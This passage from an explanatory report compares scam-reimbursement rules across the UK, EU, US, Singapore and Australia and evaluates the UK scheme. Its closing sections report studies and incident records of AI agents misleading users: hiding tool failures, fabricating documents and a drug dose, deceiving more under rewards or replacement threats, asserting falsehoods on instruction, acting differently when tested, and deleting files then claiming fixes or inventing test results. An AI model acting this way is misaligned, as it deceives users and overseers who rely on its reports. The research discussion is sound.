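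None of the new regulation was in force in early December 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, according to Jornal Económico's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas* (2026). The full Parliament's vote is scheduled for 14 December, according to the Portugal Brief. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the wider name check after 27 months. If it enters into force in January 2027, consumers will get the impersonation refund in October 2028 and the wider name check in April 2029.

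### The United States: who sent the payment

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects consumers against an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". This is a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

If a caller tricks a consumer into reading out a passcode and then uses it to send $4,000, the transfer meets all three conditions. The bank might object that Regulation E excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access. But under the official commentary, that exclusion doesn't apply to access obtained through fraud or robbery, and in 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that this covers a consumer deceived into sharing account details. If the caller instead persuades the consumer to send the $4,000, the first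 condition isn't met and the consumer has no right to a refund under Regulation E.

Under US law, a consumer's carelessness does not increase their liability for unauthorised transfers, but slow reporting does. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or other means of access within two business days of learning of the loss bears at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and a consumer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement showing it can lose whatever the fraudster takes after those 60 days. Under the official commentary, even writing a PIN on a debit card does not increase the consumer's liability, although this is close to the EU's example of gross negligence. US law therefore protects careless customers better than European law does when a thief uses their credentials. It gives less protection than UK law to careful customers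 who are tricked into paying.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have extended the protection to payments that consumers were defrauded into making, and split the cost between the sending and receiving institutions. It did not pass in that Congress.

### Wires and mistaken account numbers

Different rules apply to wire transfers, which Americans often use for large payments. Courts have traditionally decided these disputes under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that if the customer did not authorise a wire, liability depends mainly on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. If it did, the customer may bear the loss even though somebody else sent the order. A deceived customer who sends the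 wire personally has authorised it, so the bank's security procedures do not matter.

A deceived payer is also unlikely to recover the money from the receiving bank. In *Studco v 1st Advantage*, a fraudster posing as a steel supplier emailed new bank details to a manufacturer, which sent more than $550,000 to an account in somebody else's name. A trial judge ordered the credit union that held the account to repay the money, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2025. Article 4A lets a receiving institution rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name doesn't match. The credit union's software had generated warnings about the mismatch, but no employee had read them, and the court did not count the warnings as actual knowledge.

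### The Citibank and Zelle cases

New York's attorney general is trying to bring consumer wires under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the more protective federal statute, in a case against Citibank. The case concerns thefts in which fraudsters got into customers' accounts and wired the money out. Citibank argues that Congress excluded wires from the act. In January 2025, District Judge Oetken allowed part of the case to continue in *Opinion and Order*. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025), he held that the exclusion does not prevent liability for a fraudulent order that takes money out of a consumer's account in connection with a wire. On this view, Congress excluded the transfer between the banks but not the debit that precedes it.

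Perera (2026) reports in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank when the appeal court heard argument on 6 April 2026. The court had not ruled a month later, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026), which describes decades of case law supporting the bank. A win for New York would greatly help customers whose passwords were stolen, but not those who sent the wire themselves, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer would stay the same.

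Those customers have mostly had to argue that the bank should have noticed the fraud. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge threw out one such claim. A man had lost nearly $4 million from his family trusts to scammers he met on social media, and he accused Citibank of ignoring red flags.

Zelle, an instant payment network owned by large US banks, has attracted similar complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued its operator, Early Warning Services, and three of the banks in December 2024, then dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator in August 2025, accusing it of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. A state judge refused to dismiss the New York case in July 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). The ruling lets the state try to prove its claims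 but does not decide whether they are true.

This case could help deceived senders more than the Citibank case because it concerns whether the operator built and ran the network safely, rather than who initiated the payment. Zelle has also required its member banks to refund some victims of impostor scams since June 2023, but this is a network policy, and Regulation E gives consumers no equivalent right.

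### Singapore: an order of liability

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework grew out of a wave of fake text messages in late 2021, which cost about 790 customers of the bank OCBC a total of S$13.7 million. OCBC repaid them voluntarily. The framework, a set of guidelines from the country's financial and telecom regulators, took effect on 16 December 2024.

The framework covers phishing in which a victim follows a link to a fake website or app, enters their credentials and loses money in a payment they did not authorise. Banks have to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after someone activates a new digital security token, send alerts about payments and risky account changes, and let customers report fraud and block their accounts at any hour. They must also watch for accounts being emptied quickly. Telecom companies have to block text messages whose sender names come from unapproved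 sources, and filter known phishing links.

Singapore's regulators set a fixed order for who bears the loss. If a victim loses S$4,000 and the bank failed in one of its duties, the bank bears the full loss. If the bank complied but the telecom company did not, the telecom company bears it. If both complied, the victim bears it. The regulators put the bank first because it holds the customer's money. The customer must report the scam promptly and cooperate with the investigation, including by making a police report. A customer who is dissatisfied with the result can go to a dispute resolution body or to court.

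The framework does not cover people who knowingly authorise a payment to a fraudster, however convincing the lie was. It also does not cover people who read out their password over the telephone, because it applies only to digital phishing.

Singapore lets the police block payments that customers insist on making. Since July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act 2025 has allowed them to order banks to restrict a person's account, initially for up to 30 days, if they reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer. This power would have suited the Philipps' case, in which a police officer visited the couple before either large payment but could not convince them.

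### Australia: liability for breaking a duty

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament enacted in February 2025, mainly covers scams in which the victim takes part, such as by sending the money. A separate voluntary code covers unauthorised payments. The government intended the framework to apply first to banks, telecom companies and digital platforms that provide social media, paid search advertising or direct messaging.

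Companies in these sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, respond to reports of them, and share what they learn with the regulator. What is reasonable depends partly on a company's size, its services and the scam risks its customers face. Sector codes add more specific duties. A company that delays a suspicious payment in good faith is protected from liability for up to 28 days while it investigates, if its response is proportionate. The largest penalties exceed A$50 million.

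A victim can claim compensation from a company whose breach caused the loss, first through the company's own complaints process, then through an external ombudsman scheme or the courts. A court could divide the loss between several companies according to their responsibility, for example if a platform ignored reports about a fake advertisement and a bank missed obvious signs of fraud in the payment that followed. If every company involved took reasonable steps, the victim gets no compensation, even if the victim was careful.

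The Act did not impose these duties on any company immediately. The minister must first designate a sector, and in November 2025 the Treasury was still consulting on draft designations and the content of the codes. A victim's rights therefore depend on whether the relevant duty had taken effect when the scam took place.

### The £4,000 invoice in five jurisdictions

In case 1, a caller posing as the supplier gives the user false bank details. The table applies if the user is a consumer, both accounts are in the same country, and a court treats the order as the user's own.

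| Jurisdiction | Who normally bears the £4,000 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The two payment firms bear £1,950 each and the user up to £100 | The user was grossly negligent or reported too late |
| European Union, present directive | The user | The bank failed to check the payee's name where it had to |
| European Union, new regulation | The user, because the caller did not pose as the bank | The bank failed to check the name properly, or cannot show that both firms monitored the payment |
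| United States | The user, who sent the payment | A payment network's own refund policy |
| Singapore | The user, who authorised the payment | A voluntary payment by the bank |
| Australia | The user, unless a regulated company's breach caused the loss | Proof that a bank, telecom company or platform failed to take reasonable steps, if the duty had started |

If the caller had posed as the user's bank and displayed the bank's telephone number, only the new EU regulation would clearly change the outcome. The user would get back the whole £4,000, slightly more than in the UK.

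### Fault or near-automatic reimbursement

Supporters of fault-based rules object to making a bank pay for a scam it could not have stopped, and they worry about false claims. The Payments Association, an industry body, predicted in its *Response to PSR Consultation on APP Scams* (2022) that under the UK's plans, fraudsters would recruit customers to report genuine transfers as scams and reward them for it. This is a real risk, but fault-based rules do not remove it entirely. A dishonest customer can still invent a scam where the bank happens to have broken a duty, or deny having sent a payment at all.

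A better argument for fault-based rules is that they can cover more kinds of companies. Australia can make a social media company pay if it carelessly ran the advertisement that started the scam, whereas the UK scheme charges only payment firms. Automatic reimbursement alone would have difficulty doing the same, because there is no obvious reason to charge a platform for a payment it had nothing to do with.

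Victims have difficulty proving that a bank failed in its duties. A person who has lost £4,000 does not know what the bank's monitoring system detected, and could easily spend more than that finding out. Singapore reduces this problem by choosing duties that are simple to check, such as sending an alert. But a bank that has performed these duties owes nothing, so it has less reason to invest in protection that the regulators did not think of. Australia instead requires "reasonable steps", which a bank is less able to satisfy by following a checklist, but this standard also makes a victim's case harder to litigate.

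Near-automatic reimbursement avoids most of this inquiry and gives firms a reason to prevent any scam they would have to pay for. Its weakness is that it covers only some scams. Under Article 59 of the new EU regulation, if two people lost the same sum to equally skilful callers, only the one whose caller impersonated a bank would have a right to a refund.

A country can also use one approach for the customer and the other for the companies. The EU does this for bank impersonation by having the bank refund the consumer first and then letting it seek compensation from another payment firm or a hosting provider that was responsible. The consumer does not have to work out which company failed, because that dispute is left to businesses that have the records and can afford lawyers. A country could extend this arrangement to other scams without making banks bear the whole cost, though they would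 still bear it whenever nobody else was at fault.

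## What happened after UK banks had to reimburse

In October 2024 the UK shifted more of the losses from APP scams off deceived customers and onto the firms that handled their payments. Supporters expected firms to stop more scams, and critics expected customers to take less care. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, is the best available test of both predictions. The consultancy found that the amount stolen through these scams was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, but it could not determine how much of the fall was due to the new rule.

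### How the evaluators measured the change

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics could not run the ideal test, which would compare firms that had to reimburse with similar firms that did not. Instead, it compared the periods before and after the rule and looked for signs that the rule had caused the difference. The regulator used its legal powers to obtain data from 23 firms. The main comparison uses 19 of them, which handle about 95% of Faster Payments. The evaluators also held 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms, and received 15 responses to a voluntary survey.

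They assigned each scam to the month in which the victim paid, and counted only scams reported within six months. Without this limit, recent months would look better than they were, because some victims had not yet come forward. Firms supplied the data between December 2025 and February 2026, so victims of the latest scams had less than six months to report them, which may exaggerate the fall a little.

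The "before" period runs from April to December 2023 and the "after" period from October 2024 to September 2025. The nine months between them count as a transition, since firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them. The evaluators then fitted this regression to the monthly totals:

money lost in a month = a + b₁ × transition + b₂ × after + summer terms + error

Here *a* is the normal monthly loss in 2023, and *b₂* is how much that changed under the scheme. The summer terms adjust for June to September, when losses peak. The estimate of *b₂* was −£6.1 million a month, or −£73 million a year. Starting the transition three months earlier or later gave an estimated fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month, and leaving out the summer terms gave a larger fall.

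The result is highly statistically significant, but other changes at about the same time may have contributed to it. In October 2024 the government also gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments, and the regulator extended payee name checks to more firms in 2023 and 2024. Frontier Economics thinks most of the effect of name checks came earlier, because the largest banks had used them since 2020. It also argues that fraud would probably have grown without the scheme, as more people paid online and fraudsters used AI. If so, the rule prevented more than £73 million of losses a year.

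### Less money lost and more repaid

The table gives the main results from Frontier Economics. For the reimbursement rates, "before" means April 2023 to September 2024 and "after" means January to September 2025. The "Code" is the earlier voluntary scheme. TSB counts as a signatory here because of its refund guarantee.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to scams per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
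| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Average scam payment | £779 | £749 |
| Share of losses reimbursed, all firms | 54% | 65% |
| Share reimbursed by firms in the Code | 64% | 73% |
| Share reimbursed by other firms | 16% | 35% |

The number of scam payments rose again, reaching 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives, and some from scams that demand a fee in advance. Some firms reported that after they tightened checks on large payments, fraudsters told victims to send several smaller ones.

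The Payment Systems Regulator gives a higher reimbursement rate, 97%, for claims within the scheme's scope. The two figures are compatible because the 65% measures refunds as a share of all money lost in confirmed scams, which at most firms includes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges that the scheme does not cover. The 65% figure is more useful to someone who has just discovered a scam, since they don't yet know whether their bank will decide that the scheme applies.

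Firms as a group paid out no more than before. The higher reimbursement rate would have cost them an extra £39 million a year if fraud had stayed at its 2023 level, but they saved the same amount on refunds for scams that no longer happened. The change in individual firms' yearly bills ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. Customers gained about £73 million a year: £39 million in extra refunds and £34 million in avoided losses that their banks would not have refunded.

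### What firms did when they had to pay

Under the voluntary Code, the sending firm paid for refunds and the receiving firm generally paid nothing. A bank that refunded its own deceived customers therefore had little financial reason to check whether other customers' accounts were receiving stolen money. Fraudsters depend on these "mule accounts" to receive money and pass it on. The new scheme charged receiving firms half of each refund, which gave every firm a new reason to look for mule accounts. The incentive to check outgoing payments changed most at firms that had not signed the Code.

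The firms with the most to lose under the rule improved the most, as would be expected if the rule caused the fall in fraud. Before the scheme, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest. Frontier Economics found that the five worst firms cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut them at all. For outgoing fraud, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while the changes at the five best ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase.

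Some of this pattern might have appeared without the rule. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even if nobody does anything, and firms with weak controls had the most room to improve. But luck is unlikely to explain differences as large as 25-fold over nine months, and the interviews describe how the rule changed firms' decisions.

One firm outside the Code had expected reimbursement to cost it £15 million to £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm introduced new machine-learning models, clearer warnings, closer monitoring of incoming money and a way to hold payments while staff investigated. It said reducing its financial risk was "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

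A large bank that had signed the Code said it would have made the same changes to outgoing payments without the rule. But sharing liability equally with other firms strengthened its internal case for spending money on finding mule accounts. Without the rule, it would not have made major changes to that work while another large project was under way.

Of the 23 firms, 20 increased their monitoring of outgoing payments, around 15 changed their warnings, around 12 intervened directly with customers more often, and eight introduced holds on risky payments. The rule was one reason for these changes, but firms also wanted to protect customers, keep their trust and respond to more sophisticated scams. Several had already planned some of the spending.

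One bank added an indicator to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone to the customer. Together with new detection rules, the indicator contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams in which someone impersonated the bank. The bank supplied this figure, and there was no comparison group. Still, the indicator would be useful to someone like Mr R, the Santander customer whose caller posed as his bank, because it corrects the false belief without relying on the customer to become suspicious.

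Other victims are harder to help. Staff sometimes need several calls, some lasting hours, to persuade a customer that a romance or an investment is fake, and they do not always succeed. Small purchases rarely look unusual enough to justify a call, and one firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent".

### Whether customers became careless

Before the launch, many firms predicted moral hazard. The Payment Systems Regulator now says there is no evidence of reckless consumer behaviour. That fairly describes what the evaluators found, but their measures could have missed a moderate effect.

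Firms refused about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, because the customer had breached the consumer standard of caution. These rates are weak evidence of how carefully people pay, because three of the standard's four duties apply after the scam. Firms most often refused these claims because the customer had not answered their questions. Nobody recorded such refusals before October 2024, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. Firms also disagree about how to apply the standard. One refused 28% of claims by value on this ground, while another had refused none because it considered the threshold for gross negligence extremely high.

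Frontier Economics also looked at customers who claimed more than once. Their share of claims was rising before the scheme began and did not rise noticeably faster afterwards. However, the data cover only repeat claims at the same firm, so a customer who claimed once from each of two banks would not be counted as a repeat claimant.

False claims seem to be rare, although they are hard to detect. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded the customer had invented the scam. Suspected false claims at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, and their value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. Larger firms outside the Code accounted for the whole increase. Even if all the suspected claims were false, £2.8 million a quarter is small compared with the roughly £20 million that firms were refunding each month by the summer of 2025.

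The main problem with this test of moral hazard is that most people had not heard of the scheme. In a January 2025 survey of 1,509 people, only 24% knew about it. If everyone who knew became 10% more likely to fall for a scam, total scams would rise by only 2.4%, which would be almost impossible to detect while the total was falling for other reasons. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that reimbursement did not cause widespread carelessness in its first year, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone knew about the scheme.

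Customers might expect a refund without knowing the rule, because banks were already refunding more than half of losses before it took effect. In the same survey, 53% of people who had previously been reimbursed were confident of getting their money back again, compared with 30% of victims who had not been reimbursed and 25% of people who had never been victims. These figures don't show how carefully people make payments. Victims also have reasons besides money to avoid another scam. Only 15% said the experience had no long-term effect on them, and almost half trusted other people less.

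Some firms thought that any customer carelessness would show up first in small purchases, and payments in purchase scams did increase by more than 10%. But the increase could also have happened because fraudsters moved to payments that banks rarely check.

### Fraud abroad and fraud reported late

Losses from scams involving international payments, which the scheme excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. Frontier Economics could not determine how much of this increase the rule caused. If the rule caused all of it, the extra £39 million would offset more than half of the £73 million fall in domestic losses. Most interviewees believed that fraudsters had at least partly moved to other kinds of payment.

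The evidence of a shift to cryptocurrency is weaker. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were growing before the regulator finalised the scheme and fell slightly once it was in force. Most firms also included these payments in their scam data, so the 21% fall already accounts for much of the increase. Losses from unauthorised payments hardly changed, at £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025.

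Investment scams are a larger gap in the evaluation. They made up 29% of scam losses in April 2023, but victims may believe for months or years that their investment is real. Refundee, which handles victims' claims, submitted data on 594 cases suggesting that the average delay may be as long as 18 months, though its clients may not be typical. If the figure is roughly right, many of these victims will also miss the scheme's 13-month deadline.

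Late reporting also helps explain why UK Finance reported a rise in fraud while Frontier Economics reported a fall. UK Finance's figure for domestic scams against consumers through Faster Payments rose by 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. If someone paid a fraudster in March 2024 and the bank closed the claim in June 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, but Frontier Economics counts it in the transition period. When Frontier Economics regrouped its data by the date of the claim, the level and trend were close to UK Finance's.

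This shows the two sets of data are consistent, but it doesn't completely explain the rise. Even without investment scams, claims in UK Finance's data were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Slow reporting of romance scams may be part of the reason. More victims may also have claimed because refunds had become easier to get, although the evaluators found no evidence of this. The fall in fraud may look smaller once the late reports arrive. The evidence that liability changed how firms behave is stronger than the evidence that total losses fell by a fifth.

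### Costs and unequal treatment

Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting data. This rough estimate comes from 17 firms. Where a firm couldn't say how much of a cost was due to the policies, the evaluators assumed 50% for the low estimate and 80% for the high one.

Subtracting these costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics then added £18 million, assuming that scams not yet reported had fallen at the same rate as the others, and subtracted £39 million in case the scheme had caused the whole increase in international scams. This changes the result to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The consultancy still thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would probably have grown otherwise. That is plausible, but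 it is a judgement about what would have happened without the rule. The calculation also leaves out effects that the consultancy could not value, such as the distress that victims avoided and the inconvenience of extra checks on payments.

The regulator says there is no evidence that firms left the market, but the evaluators mention Tred, a small financial technology company that closed in early 2025 and gave the scheme as a key reason.

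Customers' chances of a refund still depend heavily on where they bank. Firms reimbursed between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses. Differences in record-keeping and in how many customers buy cryptocurrency explain some of the range, but firms also decide claims differently. They classed between 2% and 38% of claims as coming from vulnerable customers. Five firms rejected about a fifth of their claims by value as civil disputes, while some others rejected 2% or less. Firms outside the Code deducted an excess from 93% of claims, compared with 53% at firms that had signed it. The Payment Systems Regulator has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on making treatment more consistent.

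Cutting the reimbursement cap from £415,000 to £85,000 has so far mattered less than the regulator expected. The regulator had predicted that the cut would reduce compulsory refunds by £30 million a year, but only 108 eligible claims exceeded £85,000 in the first year. Firms voluntarily paid part of the excess on those claims, which left victims £5.3 million short. The original cap would have covered £4.9 million of that. The shortfall will probably grow, however, because victims tend to report large investment scams late.

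### From payment firms to agent providers

The UK's experience supports making companies bear losses when they can change the systems that lead to them. Receiving firms are the clearest example. They had never dealt with the victim, but they began looking for mule accounts in earnest once they owed half of each refund. An agent provider has more control over a misleading request than a receiving firm has over a scam. In case 3, where the agent guesses the payee and then asks for approval to "pay the usual supplier", the provider could make the software disclose the guess, which even a careful user cannot do.

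These results might not carry over to AI agents. A small number of regulated firms handle nearly all Faster Payments, and the regulator could order them to reimburse customers and supply data. The payment system also records how much money moved and which firm received it, so splitting a refund in half is easy. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, someone has to put a value on them, and may then have to work out whether the fault lay with the AI model, the product built around it or a document the agent had read.

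The evaluation also concerns fraud by outsiders. A provider might find it easier to prevent its own software's mistakes than a stranger's lies, but the UK banks' experience doesn't show whether this is true.

Agent providers might also copy payment firms' less helpful responses. Those firms added warnings, questions and delays, and one company complained that some payments started through another company's app or website took customers through six to 16 screens. A provider worried about liability could likewise ask users to approve more actions, although this would probably worsen approval fatigue. It would have particular reason to do so if the user's approval released it from liability, which the UK scheme does not allow for payment firms.

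## Tests and incident reports of AI agents misinforming their users

Making agent providers pay for misleading approval requests would achieve little if AI agents rarely sent them. In tests, agents often give users a false account of their work, especially when a tool fails or the task rewards a good result. Some public reports also attribute lost and damaged files to approval requests that did not show what a command would do. But nobody has measured how often any of this happens in ordinary use.

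An agent can misinform its user through a plain error, such as misreading a digit in an account number, or by omitting something important, such as the fact that a command will also delete a folder. It can repeat a falsehood that an outsider planted, as in case 2, where a fraudster sends a false invoice. It can also contradict its own record, as in case 3, where it logs that it guessed the payee and then asks to "pay the usual supplier". Most of the tests check for such contradictions, which should be the easiest for an agent provider to catch because its own system holds both the statement and the evidence against it.

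### Reporting success after a failure

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 AI models simple tasks that they could not complete as instructed. Each model worked as an agent with web search and file-reading tools, some of which the researchers had disabled. The 200 tasks came from fields such as medicine, economics and law. The instructions never encouraged the agent to lie, and it could always have told the user what had gone wrong.

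The researchers define deception by judging the same task twice. Let Φ equal 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Judging by the agent's final report, R, gives the result the user would believe. Judging by τ, the full record of what the agent did, gives the real result. If g is the user's goal, the agent has deceived the user when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Since Φ is always 0 or 1, this happens only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The definition does not require intent. An agent that invents data is honest under it if the agent discloses that it did so.

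| What the researchers arranged | What they counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answering without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55.0% and 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90.0% |
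| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% and 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting that it is missing | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

Some agents also wrote the missing document themselves and passed it off as the download. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those in which the file did not exist. In another task, an agent could not find a drug's dose in the file it was searching, so it picked a number and gave a plausible explanation.

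The task with the similar file is close to case 3 because the agent cannot get what the user asked for, uses the nearest match instead, and presents the result as if it were what the user requested. More than half the time, the user would not have learned of the substitution.

These percentages apply only to tasks that had already gone wrong. If a tool failed in one task out of 100, and the agent hid 62.5% of those failures, the user would get a false account in about 0.6% of all tasks. The percentages also count as deceptive some omissions that might do no harm, such as when an agent knew the right answer and gave it without mentioning the broken tool. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them.

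Many of the original tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that demand for three of the models that had done badly, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Approval requests also tend to be short and follow a fixed pattern, which may leave an agent little room to explain that it could not find the supplier's account.

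Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also lowered the rates, but they still ranged from 25% to 50%. Asking an agent to be honest therefore protects a user only partly.

### Rewards, deadlines and weak checks

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what makes agents more likely to give false accounts. For *DECEPEVAL*, they wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings and ran them on nine models. Both tasks in a pair contain the same facts and tools, but one adds an inducement, such as a threat of replacement if the agent misses a deadline, a reward for a good result, a checking system that accepts whatever the agent reports, or an order that conflicts with telling the truth.

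The researchers define deception as misrepresenting the situation, through false or misleading statements or actions, in pursuit of a goal. The prompts and tools give the agent the relevant facts, so a false statement is less likely to come from ignorance. The table gives the average rate of deception across the nine models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Type of task | Neutral version | Version with an inducement |
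|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% (2.2% to 23.8%) | 51.3% (27.1% to 80.6%) |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% (1.6% to 22.2%) | 37.3% (10.7% to 68.1%) |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31.3% (1.5% to 58.3%) | 87.0% (47.8% to 99.6%) |

A low rate of false reports in the neutral version did not predict a low rate under an inducement. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6%. A company that tested this model only under neutral conditions would have badly misjudged how it behaves when a false report offers some advantage.

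With an inducement, the rate was 72.7% in finance and organisational management but 37.2% in software engineering. Xu and colleagues suggest that software tests expose false claims of success, whereas checking a financial claim may require someone to reconstruct several steps. The £4,000 invoice presents the same difficulty, because nothing tests whether the payee is the usual supplier unless the agent provider or the bank adds a check.

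Adding incentives sometimes reduced deception. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a single incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of tasks and refused in 24.2%. With all four kinds of incentive, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. The researchers think the combination made the invitation to deceive more obvious. If so, a model's safety training may work better against a blatant request to cheat than against an ordinary bonus for finishing.

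An AI model, Claude Fable 5, judged all the results. Volunteers checked 100 of them, and their combined verdict matched the model's in 97. Most disagreements were about implicit concealment, which the model flagged more readily, so the rates are probably more reliable for outright false statements than for omissions.

Neither column gives the rate a typical user would experience, because the researchers chose the inducements for their likely effect and built tool failures into some of the neutral tasks. The higher rates are still relevant to real work, where deadlines, bonuses and superficial checks are normal.

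Both studies mainly examined what agents report about their work, not the requests they send before acting. But false reports can also affect approvals, because users often approve the next step based on the last report. If an agent falsely reports that it has checked the supplier's bank details, a user who reads the payment request carefully may still approve it because of that report.

### What the laboratories report

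Anthropic's own tests show large improvements. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, the testing and safety report released with a new model. According to the card, Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 invents facts and flatters users much less than Sonnet 4.6 did. Yet Sonnet 5 deceived in 53% of the neutral long tasks in Xu and colleagues' test. Both results can be right, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still do badly on a different, harder test.

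The model's record in real work looks worse than the 4.6% suggests. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, which found six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts, which is exactly what misleads the user in case 3. The review is useful because employees were using the model for their own work, but its list of failures does not show how often they occurred.

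Honesty has not improved steadily across models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied with system prompts (standing instructions, usually from the business that builds a product on the model) that told it to assert things it knew to be false. The company supplying the agent can therefore be the source of a falsehood, even if no fraudster is involved and the model has made no mistake.

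OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal programming work. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than dishonesty, and OpenAI warns that the model may still be unreliable in some settings even if no failures were observed. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. That could make cases like case 3 harder to prove, because the user needs a record that contradicts the request.

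For falsehoods planted by outsiders, the laboratories mostly test whether models resist hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in one of OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside company's test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

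These results are relevant to the hidden instructions in the RUSI commentary's invoice, but less so to an ordinary false invoice, which contains a wrong account number and no instruction for the agent to resist. An agent could pass every prompt injection test and still tell its user that the fraudster's account belongs to the supplier.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a November post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know whether a model that is rarely dishonest in a test would be as honest in a real workplace.

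### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints come from people using agents for real work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness not shown to cause harm. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

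User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Those users received no request, so they did not approve a misleading one. In 31 reports, the request was uninformative, and some reports belong to both groups.

The uninformative requests typically displayed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Such a request can be accurate and still mislead by omission. The software around the AI model controls what is displayed and is often the source of the omission. That software was a factor in 218 of the 290 reports, and the model was a factor in 168.

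Only 21 reports involved planted instructions. The model's own mistakes were much more common, with 130 reports of actions that did not match what the user wanted. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded what agents did after causing damage. In cases where the agent's response was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and apologised in 21%. In the other 11%, it made false claims that the researchers call lies, such as reporting fixes it had not made or inventing test results. The boundary between carrying on and lying is unclear. For example, one agent erased a file and then reported that no problems had occurred. It may not have known about the problem, or it may have been hiding it.

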